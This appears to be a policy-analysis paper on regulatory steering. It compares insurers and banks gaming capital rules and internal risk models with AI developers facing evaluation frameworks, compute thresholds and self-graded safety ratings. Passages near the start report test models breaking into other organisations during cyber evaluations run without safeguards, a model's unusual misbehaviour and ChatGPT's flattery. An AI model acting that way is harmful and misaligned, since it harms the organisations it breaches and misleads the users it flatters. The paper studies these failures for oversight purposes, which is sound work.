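The rules gave developers a reason to worry less about a model in testing than about one on sale, and the break-ins revealed a danger that the companies' scores had not shown. The sycophancy case had the same two signs.

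Here too, nobody has shown that AI companies shifted risky work in-house to avoid duties tied to release. They have always had to train and test models before releasing them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both put a lot of effort into internal safety. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered the highest-risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company began a security drive in April that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company admits that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had generally reviewed only a sample of the records after the tests ended.

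Neglect explains this pattern better than steering does. The companies seem to have misjudged where the danger was, since a company exploiting weak rules on internal work would be unlikely to have spent so much protecting other parts of that work. Comparing the companies can't settle which explanation is right, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had such incidents while working under similar rules. A useful comparison would need a developer whose duties began at the first training run.

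The evaluation regime may also have contributed through the tests themselves. Cybersecurity is on the developers' lists, and measuring it accurately means running a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic notes that such tests also favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times. Testing for one risk thus exposed other organisations to a risk that nobody was scoring. This was a side effect of measurement, as the lack of a containment score was not why the companies chose these tests, but it is still a drawback of the regime. State attorneys general have demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the breach until it can show they are safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

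Commercial demand affected Mythos 5, though it explains little about OpenAI's prototype, which was never for sale. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and stopping, and one without them. The company had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of whether the model behaved as intended, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

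Of everything the developers have disclosed about the two cases, this decision comes closest to accepting a poorly measured risk in return for a measured gain. Anthropic's tests barely detected the loss. But the gain was a product that people preferred to use, and Anthropic does not describe any framework or threshold as having influenced the choice. A better test of biased reasoning might have changed the decision, so the gap in measurement mattered even if it wasn't the reason for the choice.

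Other evidence from Anthropic suggests that unmeasured risks don't always get worse when a company works on something else. Before the incidents, Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely. When it later tested older models for this on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, most averaged between about 4.5 and 6, while the two newest averaged below 2. Anthropic thinks the improvement came from training changes it had made for other reasons. In the model of divided effort, this corresponds to a negative *g*, which means that one kind of safety work makes another easier.

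OpenAI's new monitoring may be another example. The company told reporters that its safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also cited the possible Critical rating of its Astra model. A result in a scored category thus helped justify monitoring that can also catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

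### The search for a motive

No public study, leaked document or testimony so far shows that a developer chose an area because no test scored it. Even OpenAI's accusers allege a different motive. The Florida Attorney General alleges in a complaint that the company designed ChatGPT's flattery to prolong conversations, which would give it more training data and sell more subscriptions. The eight states that sued in October also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked other companies, and attribute both harms to the pursuit of profit.

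Internal records could still show that the scoring played a part. In June 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reported that New York's attorney general had subpoenaed the company on behalf of a group of states. The subpoena covers documents on user engagement and retention, among other subjects, and information on internal policies. Staffing plans and launch reviews from before and after the framework's adoption might show whether managers ever moved staff from work on emotional reliance to work on a scored risk, and why.

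## Taking the riskiest item in a category, or staying just below a threshold

Economists have measured how much extra risk insurers and banks take within a category, where it doesn't worsen their score. The natural place to look for similar behaviour in AI is laws that apply once a developer has used a set amount of computing power to train a model, because the developer can stop just below it.

Suppose a bank has $8 million of capital and lends $100 million to companies. The loans all have a risk weight of 100%, so the bank needs exactly $8 million of capital when it makes them, whichever companies it chooses. Steady companies pay a margin of 2%, and their defaults cost the bank $0.5 million in an ordinary year and $3 million in a slump. Shaky companies pay 5%, and their defaults cost $2 million in an ordinary year and $14 million in a slump. By choosing the shaky companies, the bank doubles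 its profit in an ordinary year from $1.5 million to $3 million, but in a slump it loses $9 million, which is more than its capital.

### Insurers and bonds with the same rating

American insurers face capital rules much like those for banks. Regulators sort corporate bonds into six categories by credit rating. For every $100 of bonds, an insurer must hold $0.30 of capital if the rating is AAA, AA or A, $0.96 if it is BBB, and $16.96 if it is CCC. But two A-rated bonds can differ a good deal in risk, partly because rating agencies are slow to update ratings. Investors usually demand a higher yield, or promised annual return, on the riskier one.

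Becker and Ivashina (2015), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, compared the bonds that insurers bought with those bought by mutual funds and pension funds, whose regulators do not tie capital to ratings. Overall, insurers preferred safer ratings. Within the top two categories, they did the opposite. Before the financial crisis, Becker and Ivashina found, insurers held 63% of the lowest-yielding quarter of these bonds and 86% of the highest-yielding quarter. (The percentages are shares of what the three groups held between them.)

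The bonds insurers favoured did not earn more than the ones they avoided, and their monthly returns varied almost twice as much, which suggests that insurers were not simply good at spotting bargains. Differences in duration or in the size of the bond issue did not explain the pattern either. The price of insurance against default also reflected differences in risk within a category. In the top category, the bonds that were most expensive to insure had a 6% chance of dropping to a lower category in the next quarter, compared with 1% for the cheapest.

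The capital rule seems to be part of the cause, because insurers with less spare capital bought higher-yielding bonds. The difference was modest, since a fall in spare capital equal to 10% of an insurer's assets was associated with an extra 0.05 percentage points of yield, about a third of the typical variation between insurers. Insurers without large shareholders to monitor the managers also bought riskier bonds, which suggests that managers had their own reasons for doing so. The capital charges stayed the same throughout the period, so insurers' behavior can't be compared before and after a change in the rule. The preference for risky bonds disappeared in the second half of 2007 and returned two years later, which means that something besides the rule affected how much of the risk it allowed insurers chose to take.

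The higher-yielding bonds did carry extra risk. When share prices collapsed in 2008 and early 2009, insurers whose bonds had yielded 0.18 percentage points more than average lost about 15 percentage points more of their market value. Some of the additional loss may have come from those companies' other risky investments.

But the categories did help. Becker and Ivashina report that insurers bought less than half as many newly issued low-rated bonds as mutual funds and pension funds combined. If a regulator had abolished the categories because insurers exploited them, insurers might well have become riskier.

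### European banks and zero-weighted government debt

EU rules gave banks a risk weight of zero on the debt of any EU government that borrowed in its own currency, so banks needed no capital against either German or Greek bonds. Investors also saw little difference between the two before 2007, when their returns had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 means that they move in perfect step. From 2008 the yields drew apart as investors began to doubt whether Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain could repay, but the risk weight stayed at zero.

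Acharya and Steffen (2015), in *The “greatest” carry trade ever?*, describe how banks responded. In a carry trade, a bank borrows cheaply for short periods, buys higher-yielding long-term bonds and keeps the difference, as long as the bonds hold their value. Acharya and Steffen studied 56 listed European banks. They used the banks' published bond holdings on five dates between 2010 and 2012, and estimated exposure on other days from how closely each bank's share price followed the bonds' prices.

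Between March and December 2010, as the yield on Spanish debt rose, Spanish banks increased their holdings of it by 23% and other European banks increased theirs by 65%. So part of these banks' exposure came from new purchases, not only from older bonds that had lost value. Banks with little capital and many risk-weighted assets tended to be more exposed to the five countries. American banks, which had to hold capital against the same debt, had no significant exposure.

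That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the American government had put new capital into its banks after the mortgage crisis, and American banks could not use European government bonds as collateral as easily as European banks could. Governments in the five countries may also have pressed their own banks to lend to them. Bailed-out banks there were more exposed, and domestic debt made up 84% of the government bonds held by banks in these countries. In the winter of 2011–12 the European Central Bank lent banks €1 trillion for three years at an initial rate of 1%, and Italian and Spanish banks bought more of their own governments' debt.

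Banks in Britain and Scandinavia bought Italian and Spanish bonds, which neither government pressure nor a preference for domestic bonds can explain. For banks outside the five countries, the evidence fits an attempt to reduce their capital requirements. Banks with many risk-weighted assets were more exposed, though banks with low capital ratios were not clearly so. Inside the five countries, banks with low capital ratios were more exposed, as one would expect if owners with little left to lose were gambling. *Unintended Consequences of ECB Liquidity* reports that later studies also found weaker banks the most prone to this trade. The bonds' zero risk weight probably contributed in both groups, but it did not change during the crisis, so its effect is hard to separate from the other causes.

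### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the examples so far, the risky bonds already existed and firms picked them out. If a category is attractive enough, sellers will also make new products to fit it.

From 2002, American regulators gave a 20% risk weight to mortgage-backed securities rated AAA or AA, compared with 50% for most first mortgages. A bank that sold $100 million of mortgages and bought $100 million of highly rated securities backed by similar mortgages cut the capital it needed from $4 million to $1.6 million. The lower weight made sense because sellers divided each pool of mortgages into layers, and the lower layers took the first losses, so the top layer was safe unless a great many households defaulted.

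But many households default together in a housing slump, when a bank can least afford the losses. Becker and Ivashina cite work by Coval, Jurek and Stafford showing that investors appeared to misprice this danger in the top layers of such products before 2008. They also cite Keys and colleagues, who found that lenders who could sell their loans on had less reason to look beyond whether a borrower met a set benchmark. Borrowers who only just met it were therefore likely to be riskier than it indicated.

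The Congressional Research Service says banks bought these securities because they yielded more than other assets with the same risk weight. That explanation fits the insurers' behaviour, but investors not subject to bank capital rules bought the securities too, so the low weight can't be the whole explanation. There is firmer evidence about a related practice. Some very large banks lowered their risk-weighted assets by moving assets into separate vehicles called conduits, but kept most of the risk because they guaranteed the conduits' debts. According to a summary by Boyson and colleagues, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez found that banks short of capital did more of this.

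### Why many banks left a gap unused

*Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?* (Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2016) examines banks that don't exploit gaps in capital rules. The gap it covers was in the definition of capital, not in the risk weights. In October 1996 the Federal Reserve let banking groups count trust preferred securities as core capital, up to a limit. These securities are economically mostly debt, since the bank eventually has to repay them and can deduct the interest for tax purposes. A bank that issued them and bought back its own shares became more indebted, but its official capital ratio stayed the same.

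The timing leaves little doubt that banks issued these securities because they counted as capital. Other companies had issued them since 1993, but Boyson and colleagues found that banks issued none until the Federal Reserve's decision. After September 2010, when new issues stopped counting as capital, no banking group with more than $500 million of assets issued any.

Even so, 339 of the 857 listed groups in the study never issued them. Boyson and colleagues think those banks did not want more risk. A bank with loyal depositors and profitable customers has a valuable business to lose if it fails, so it keeps more capital than the rules require and gains nothing from getting around them. The data support this, since banks that issued the securities had lower capital ratios and lower market values relative to their assets. The result held when the economists left out banks with over $50 billion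 of assets, so it does not depend on giant banks that expected a government rescue.

The figure of 339 abstainers overstates the banks' restraint, though. Small banks had no easy way to sell these securities until 2000, when an investment bank began to pool them, and many banks had disappeared in mergers by then or soon after. Among the banks that remained, the share with trust preferred securities rose from under 10% to about 80% by the end of 2005. Some of the abstainers may have disappeared before they would have used the gap. Similarly, if AI developers do not exploit a gap in their first few years under a law, that is weak evidence that they never will.

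### Why firms might gather below a threshold

Developers have an incentive to stay just below a threshold. As an example with invented figures, suppose three developers are each planning to train a model, and a law imposes duties that cost $10 million on any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

| Preferred size of training run | Profit at that size, before duties | Profit just below the line | Cost of stopping short | What the developer does |
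|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × the line | $60m | – | – | Trains as planned |
| 1.2 × the line | $100m | $96m | $4m | Stops just below |
| 3 × the line | $250m | $170m | $80m | Crosses and accepts the duties |

A developer stays below a threshold when the profit it gives up is smaller than the cost of the duties that apply above it. If many developers reason this way, there should be more models than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching, and it is a form of steering.

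Trust preferred securities also had a threshold. Most banks could count them for up to 25% of core capital, so banks that wanted as much as possible should have clustered at that limit. Boyson and colleagues found some clustering around 25%, but most banks that used the securities issued less than the maximum. Because they lacked full data on core capital, they used a slightly different measure, on which a bank at its legal limit could appear to be above 25%. Banks exactly at the limit would therefore have looked more spread out in their data. Detecting bunching requires accurate data on the same quantity that the law uses.

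### Computing power as a threshold

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use computing power to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is 10²⁶. Under the EU Act as adopted in 2024, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold implies, and the European Commission can adjust the threshold or designate a smaller model for closer attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds only as a first filter to select models for testing, and says that regulators should update them and add other measures.

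Computing power is convenient to measure because developers can estimate it before training begins. But it is a proxy for capability, and developers have several ways to make a more capable model with the same number of operations.

One way to stay below a threshold is to find better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that developers need about six times fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, and in about 15 months an equally capable model would take fewer than 10²⁵, putting it below both thresholds.

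Later stages of training also add capability. A developer first trains a model to predict text (pretraining), then has it try tasks and rewards good attempts (reinforcement learning). Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. SB 53 and the EU Act both count the operations in these later stages, so a developer can't avoid the thresholds just by moving work there. But if an operation adds more ability in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, the total number of operations will understate how capable the model has become. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April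 2024, roughly when developers began to concentrate on reinforcement learning, as in the two years before.

Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computing power a model spends on longer reasoning at each use. The British government's AI Security Institute found that AI agents solved harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Its *More compute, more capability* warns that tests with a low cap on computing power can miss substantial abilities. A model below the legal threshold may therefore be much more capable when a customer pays for longer reasoning.

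Meanwhile, more models will cross the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold. Raising it would reduce the paperwork but also exempt more of the models that efficient developers can build with less computing power.

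### Have AI developers aimed below the line?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the operation counts include reinforcement learning. One commenter there notes that Anthropic's wording does not rule out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

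A threshold can miss capable models because developers may need less computing power to build them than they used to, or because developers may have deliberately stayed below it to avoid the duties. The first would happen without any law, and a regulator can deal with it by updating the threshold. But developers who want to avoid the duties could stay below the new threshold too.

Anthropic's disclosure looks much more like drift. The company said that many of the models had used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer trying to avoid the threshold would have little reason to stop far below it. Computing power is expensive, so any company would like to use less. And SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish policies and report to the state, which is cheap compared with training a leading model.

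According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic has also recommended a stricter threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the change might affect his company more than most because it trains its models more efficiently. A company that had deliberately kept its models under 10²⁶ would be unlikely to propose a lower threshold. Still, the evidence covers one developer, which chose what to disclose.

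Developers normally keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders mostly can't check whether models across the industry bunch just below a threshold. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's totals. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can't distinguish a model at 90% of the threshold from one at 180%, so outside estimates can't reveal bunching even if it is common. The forecasts by Kumar and Manning and by Epoch AI cover how many models will exceed a threshold, not how many fall just below it.

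In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each developer adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. A developer would not go past each limit until it understood and monitored its models well enough. Limits based on loss would go out of date less easily than limits on the number of operations, because a better pretraining algorithm also lowers the loss. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

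Anthropic argues, in Lorica's summary, that a limit on pretraining would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, came from scores that OpenAI added at a later stage of training. Anthropic also argues that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. This is a prediction about a limit that nobody has yet had to obey, but it comes from a company that would be subject to it.

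Regulators could look for bunching themselves, since the EU AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of models that reach its training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. With accurate compute totals, officials might see a suspicious gap just above the threshold. To check whether models had clustered just below it, they would also need figures for models that developers don't have to report.

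## What happened when banks calculated their own risk weights

Insurers and banks could pick the riskiest assets in a category, but they couldn't change the category's capital charge. In 2007, a revised international agreement known as Basel II let large banks influence the charge by using their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. That estimate helped determine how much capital the loan required. Regulators wanted loans to riskier borrowers to require more capital, so that banks would gain less by seeking out those borrowers. But the change also gave banks a reason to make their borrowers look safe. German records show that banks reported a lower risk for the same company when the estimate affected their capital requirements than when it did not.

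### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

Under Basel II, a bank could keep using fixed risk weights or ask its supervisor for permission to use internal models. Every bank with permission estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year. Some also estimated other inputs, such as the share of a loan they would lose after a default.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains how the formula uses these numbers. Banks expect some losses every year and cover them with the interest they charge and the money they set aside. Capital is for the losses of an unusually bad year. The formula therefore converts the bank's estimate for a normal year into a default rate for a year so bad that only one in a thousand should be worse:

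bad-year default rate = N[(G(*PD*) + √*R* × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − *R*)]

Here *PD* is the bank's estimate, N is the cumulative normal distribution (the area under a bell curve up to a given point) and G is its inverse. Regulators set *R*, which measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. The capital needed for each euro of the loan is then:

capital = share lost after a default × (bad-year default rate − *PD*) × an adjustment for the length of the loan

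The table applies this to a €100 loan without collateral to a large company. It assumes that the bank would lose 45% of the loan after a default and that the loan has two and a half years to run. The amounts include an extra 6% that regulators then added to the formula's result.

| Bank's estimate | Bad-year default rate | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.0% | €1.70 |
| 0.55% | 10.3% | €6.20 |
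| 2.5% | 20.9% | €10.40 |
| 3.0% | 22.5% | €10.90 |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's yearly chance of default by half a percentage point saves €4.50 of capital if it starts from 0.55%, but only about 50 cents if it starts from 3%. Under the formula, small cuts therefore save the most capital when the borrower already looks safe. Those cuts would also be the hardest for a supervisor to detect. Among 1,000 borrowers, an estimate of 0.05% implies one default every two years and an estimate of 0.1% implies one a year, so it could take many years of records to tell which was right.

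### The same company, estimated twice

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used Germany's gradual introduction of these rules to check banks' estimates. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 large ones chose internal models. Each moved its loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, usually over about five years, because supervisors had to approve each portfolio's model first. Banks had to show they had already used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors had too many models to examine at once.

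During the changeover, the same bank therefore used its own estimates to set capital for some loans and still used fixed weights for others. It reported a probability of default for both kinds because it needed to show supervisors how well its models worked. Behn and colleagues compared the two kinds in the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012.

| Average, 2008–12 | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
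|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight from the formula | 59% | 49% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

When banks' risk estimates for loans affected their capital, the estimates were too low in every year, in both the downturn and the recovery. The same banks' estimates for their other loans were quite accurate, if slightly too cautious, so an unexpectedly deep recession can't easily explain the underestimates.

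But the two groups of loans went to different companies, and a model might work better for some kinds of company than for others. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two or more of these banks in the same year. Suppose a company borrows from one bank whose model is already approved for such loans and from another that is still waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default in the next year. That chance shouldn't depend on the terms of either loan, because a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all of them.

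The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. The 22% figure comes from the strictest comparison, which also allowed for differences between banks in each year. For a typical estimate of 0.38%, correcting an understatement of this size would raise the capital required per €100 of unsecured loan from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09, an increase of 12.5% to 17.5%.

Banks could also have distorted the comparison by moving the portfolios with their most optimistic models to the new rules first. Behn and colleagues think this would have been difficult, since supervisors approved the models with the best data and results first. The approved models did distinguish more accurately between companies that later defaulted and companies that did not, but their estimates were still too low. A supervisor who checked only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly would have missed this problem.

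### How much capital was missing

Behn and colleagues also calculated how much capital banks would have needed if they had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates. They ranked the loans by estimated default rate, split them into four groups with equal numbers of loans, and counted only the part of each loan not backed by collateral.

| Estimated probability of default | Unsecured loans | Capital required by banks' estimates | Capital required by actual defaults | Increase |
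|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.1% | €580bn | €10.8bn | €35.1bn | 226% |
| About 0.1–0.4% | €147bn | €5.8bn | €11.5bn | 100% |
| About 0.4–1.1% | €121bn | €8.0bn | €11.4bn | 42% |
| Above about 1.1% | €156bn | €21.1bn | €22.3bn | 6% |
| All | €1,003bn | €45.6bn | €80.3bn | 76% |

The shortfall was €34.7 billion, and about 70% of it came from the loans that looked safest. In that group, companies defaulted almost ten times as often as the banks had estimated.

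This figure probably overstates how much capital was missing because of the rule. It includes underestimates from every cause, whereas the comparison of the same company at different banks isolates the effect of using the estimate to set capital requirements. Sorting loans by their estimates also exaggerates the error in the first row, which shows the safest group. If a bank makes random mistakes, the borrowers it rates too favourably will tend to end up in that group, and actual defaults there will exceed the estimates even if the bank is honest. But random mistakes should make the estimates too high in the riskiest group, and the banks' estimates were too low there as well.

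### What banks charged for the loans

If the banks had believed these borrowers were safer, they would normally have charged them less interest. Behn and colleagues found that banks charged more when the risk estimate affected their capital requirements, even among loans to the same company in the same year. The researchers concluded that banks knew of risks that their reported estimates did not reflect.

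The evidence on interest rates is weaker than the evidence on defaults. The German register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayments and company accounts, which was possible for only 11,759 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan records. The comparison within the same company used just 1,677. A bank may also charge more because a customer has nowhere else to borrow. Still, losses on the loans are consistent with the interest rates, as final loss rates were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher on the portfolios whose estimates affected capital.

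### Banks with more to gain

If the capital rule caused the low estimates, they should have been lowest where banks saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues tested this in several ways.

For the safer half of companies, where lowering an estimate reduces required capital the most, the banks' risk estimates that affected capital were about 30% lower than those that did not. For the riskier half, they were about 12% lower.

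Among loans whose estimates affected capital requirements, banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default than better-capitalised banks did for the same company. For each percentage point lower a bank's capital ratio was, its estimate was about 2% lower. At the best-capitalised banks, defaults did not exceed the estimates. Banks that depended more on interest income also reported lower estimates, as one would expect if they cared more about the capital needed for lending.

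Larger banks reported somewhat higher estimates than smaller ones. Behn and colleagues had no firm prediction about size, since a large bank has more staff to work on reducing its capital requirement but also other ways to reduce it. Some banks could also estimate their likely loss after a default, which gave them more discretion. Their loans had lower risk weights but higher losses than those of banks that estimated only the probability of default. This counts against the idea that the estimates were wrong because supervisors had made the models too rigid.

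### New loans, not old ones

Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks exploited the rule in the most obvious way, by lowering the estimates on existing loans as soon as they began to affect capital. When a loan's portfolio moved to the new rules and the bank updated its estimate, the estimate did not change significantly.

Behn and colleagues compared loans made in the 12 months before the reform began with those made in the 12 months after. By 2009, default estimates for the newer loans fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for the older ones, and by 2010 the difference was about 1 percentage point. Among loans that still had fixed weights, there was no significant difference between older and newer ones, which suggests that the gap wasn't due to lending standards slipping everywhere in 2007, at the end of a long boom.

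Behn and colleagues suggest that banks left bad news out of the estimates. A model relies mainly on a company's accounts, but it can also include judgements about the quality of its managers or its market position. A loan officer who doubts the managers can leave that judgement out without changing the model or stating anything false. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not alleging outright fraud.

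Estimates on new loans could also be too low without any bank deliberately lowering them. If several banks honestly disagree about a company's risk, the most optimistic one needs the least capital for the loan, so it offers the best terms and wins the business, and its estimate is the one that enters the register. This would still be steering, because the rule would draw each bank toward borrowers whose risk it underestimated. But this explanation fits poorly with the higher interest rates, since a bank that wins a loan through optimism should charge less.

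Supervisors had trouble seeing this because they examined models one at a time, had hundreds to check, and had no data on the interest rates of individual loans. Behn and colleagues could look at all the models together and with hindsight. Regulators have since agreed on a minimum that limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's capital requirement.

### Evidence from other countries

Other economists have found similar patterns with less detailed data. In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2013), Mariathasan and Merrouche studied 115 banks in 21 countries that received permission to use internal models between 2007 and 2010. After approval, risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points. This raised the average bank's capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without any new capital.

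The fall alone proves little, because the Basel Committee had deliberately set the formula so that banks that paid to build models would need slightly less capital. But the fall was larger at banks with little capital and in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers. Mariathasan and Merrouche also looked at banks that later failed. Before the failure, reported risk rose at banks with fixed weights but not at banks with approved models, and it fell at banks with approved models that were also short of capital.

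In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared the risk estimates of banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. An earlier version of the paper found differences of up to one percentage point in the average probability of default across a portfolio, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third. The estimates of banks with little capital were also less closely related to the prices of the loans.

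The two studies that compare estimates for the same borrower disagree about where banks understate risk most. In Germany the gap was widest for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that a bank's capital affected its estimates more for risky ones. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, suggests that supervisors may check different things. If they look for large changes in the estimated probability of default, a bank does best to cut its estimates for safe borrowers, where a small cut reduces required capital most. If they look for unusually low risk weights, that advantage disappears, and a bank has to cut its estimate by more for risky borrowers to get the same reduction in capital.

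### Honest error

Banks can report different risks even when they aren't trying to hold less capital. Defaults by safe companies are rare, so a model built on a few good years will tend to underestimate them. One bank may also be better than another at recovering money after a default.

Colliard proposes a way to separate honest mistakes in banks' risk estimates from strategic ones. Only strategic mistakes should change with the bank's incentives. They should grow when the bank is short of capital, when customers want to borrow more or when the regulator raises capital requirements, and shrink when supervisors become harder to persuade. He cites work by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng among the studies that find banks with less capital make more optimistic estimates.

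Colliard also points to a contrast in banks' trading businesses. Before the financial crisis, banks that used their own models to predict trading losses tended to overestimate them. One suggested reason is that regulators demanded extra capital from any bank whose losses exceeded its predictions too often. If so, the threat of this penalty led the same kind of firm to err on the side of caution. Predictions of trading losses are also much easier to check, because a bank finds out every day whether they held.

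The main study on the other side is Europe Economics' *The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments* (2016), commissioned by the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a bank lobby group. It examined how much model updates changed banks' risk-weighted assets, a figure that some banks publish each year. If banks were gaming the rules, those with low profits, expensive funding or little spare capital should have made updates that lowered their risk-weighted assets. Europe Economics found no such pattern among about 40 European banks in 2014, and the updates raised risk-weighted assets slightly on average. It concluded that the result was inconsistent with widespread gaming, but conceded that some banks might still do it.

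That result is compatible with the German findings, because what Behn and colleagues found is unlikely to show up in model updates. Banks need a supervisor's approval for major changes to a model, so an update is a conspicuous way to save capital. If a bank instead rates a new borrower too favourably, the effect appears in the published figures as growth in lending, which Europe Economics did not test. Its sample of 40 banks could also have been too small to detect a modest effect. The Europe Economics study is still useful evidence that banks were not routinely rewriting their models when they ran short of capital.

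Europe Economics also cites an estimate by the Basel Committee that three-quarters of the variation in banks' risk weights for credit reflects real differences in risk. This is a good reason not to treat a low average risk weight as evidence of gaming. The Committee's estimate doesn't affect the comparison of banks' estimates for the same company, because the borrower's risk is identical.

*Risk and Risk Weights* (Korsgaard, 2019) gives further evidence that risk weights are informative. Across 48 large European banks, risk weights explained about half of the variation in the loan losses that banks projected in a 2018 stress test. Banks often made these projections with models similar to those they used for risk weights, so both could contain the same mistakes. Korsgaard therefore also compared risk weights with a measure of risk based on share prices, and again found a clear relationship.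 But the share-price measure predicted the stress-test losses better than risk weights did, especially at banks with internal models. Like the German estimates, risk weights can distinguish safer banks from riskier ones and still be too low.

### Which signs of steering each study shows

The studies differ in how many of the four signs of steering they establish.

| Study | Different consequences for the bank | Change followed the rule | Larger where banks gained more | Risk higher on a separate measure |
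|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behn and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for new loans | Yes | Yes, in defaults and losses |
| Mariathasan and Merrouche | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, at banks that failed |
| Plosser and Santos | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Partly, in loan prices |
| Europe Economics | Yes | Not tested | No link found | Not tested |

Only Behn and colleagues establish all four. They could do so because the same banks kept making estimates that had no effect on their capital. Without those estimates, the errors on the other loans might have looked like the ordinary failure of models in a financial crisis.

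The four signs most firmly establish gaming, because the clearest change was in what banks reported. It is less certain that banks also took more risk, but they did lend more. After the reform, banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. Within the banks that adopted them, loans in portfolios that had moved to the new rules grew by about 8% more than loans in portfolios that had not.

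Much of the new lending went to companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended, but those were the companies whose risk the banks understated most. Some of this lending may have paid for worthwhile investment, but Behn and colleagues do not weigh that benefit against the weaker protection from losses.

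## When AI developers grade their own models

AI developers rate their own models, much as large banks estimate the risk of their own borrowers. Unlike the banks, developers can choose the tests, run them and interpret the results without asking a supervisor. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave its Astra model a rating that added to the model's delays and costs. But earlier that year, it interpreted its own rules as exempting GPT-5.3-Codex from safeguards that critics say the rules required.

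### How OpenAI decides on a rating

Most of the steps appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report the company released with the model. OpenAI has to use its judgement at each one.

| What OpenAI decides | What would make a lower rating more likely |
|---|---|
| Which tests to build, adopt or retire | Tests that miss the dangerous skill |
| What score counts as a warning | A higher pass mark |
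| How much time, computing power and software the model gets | Less of each |
| Whether safeguards are on, and how to count questions the model refuses | Counting refusals as wrong answers |
| What to do when the results are unclear | Waiting for proof |

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee inside OpenAI, then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

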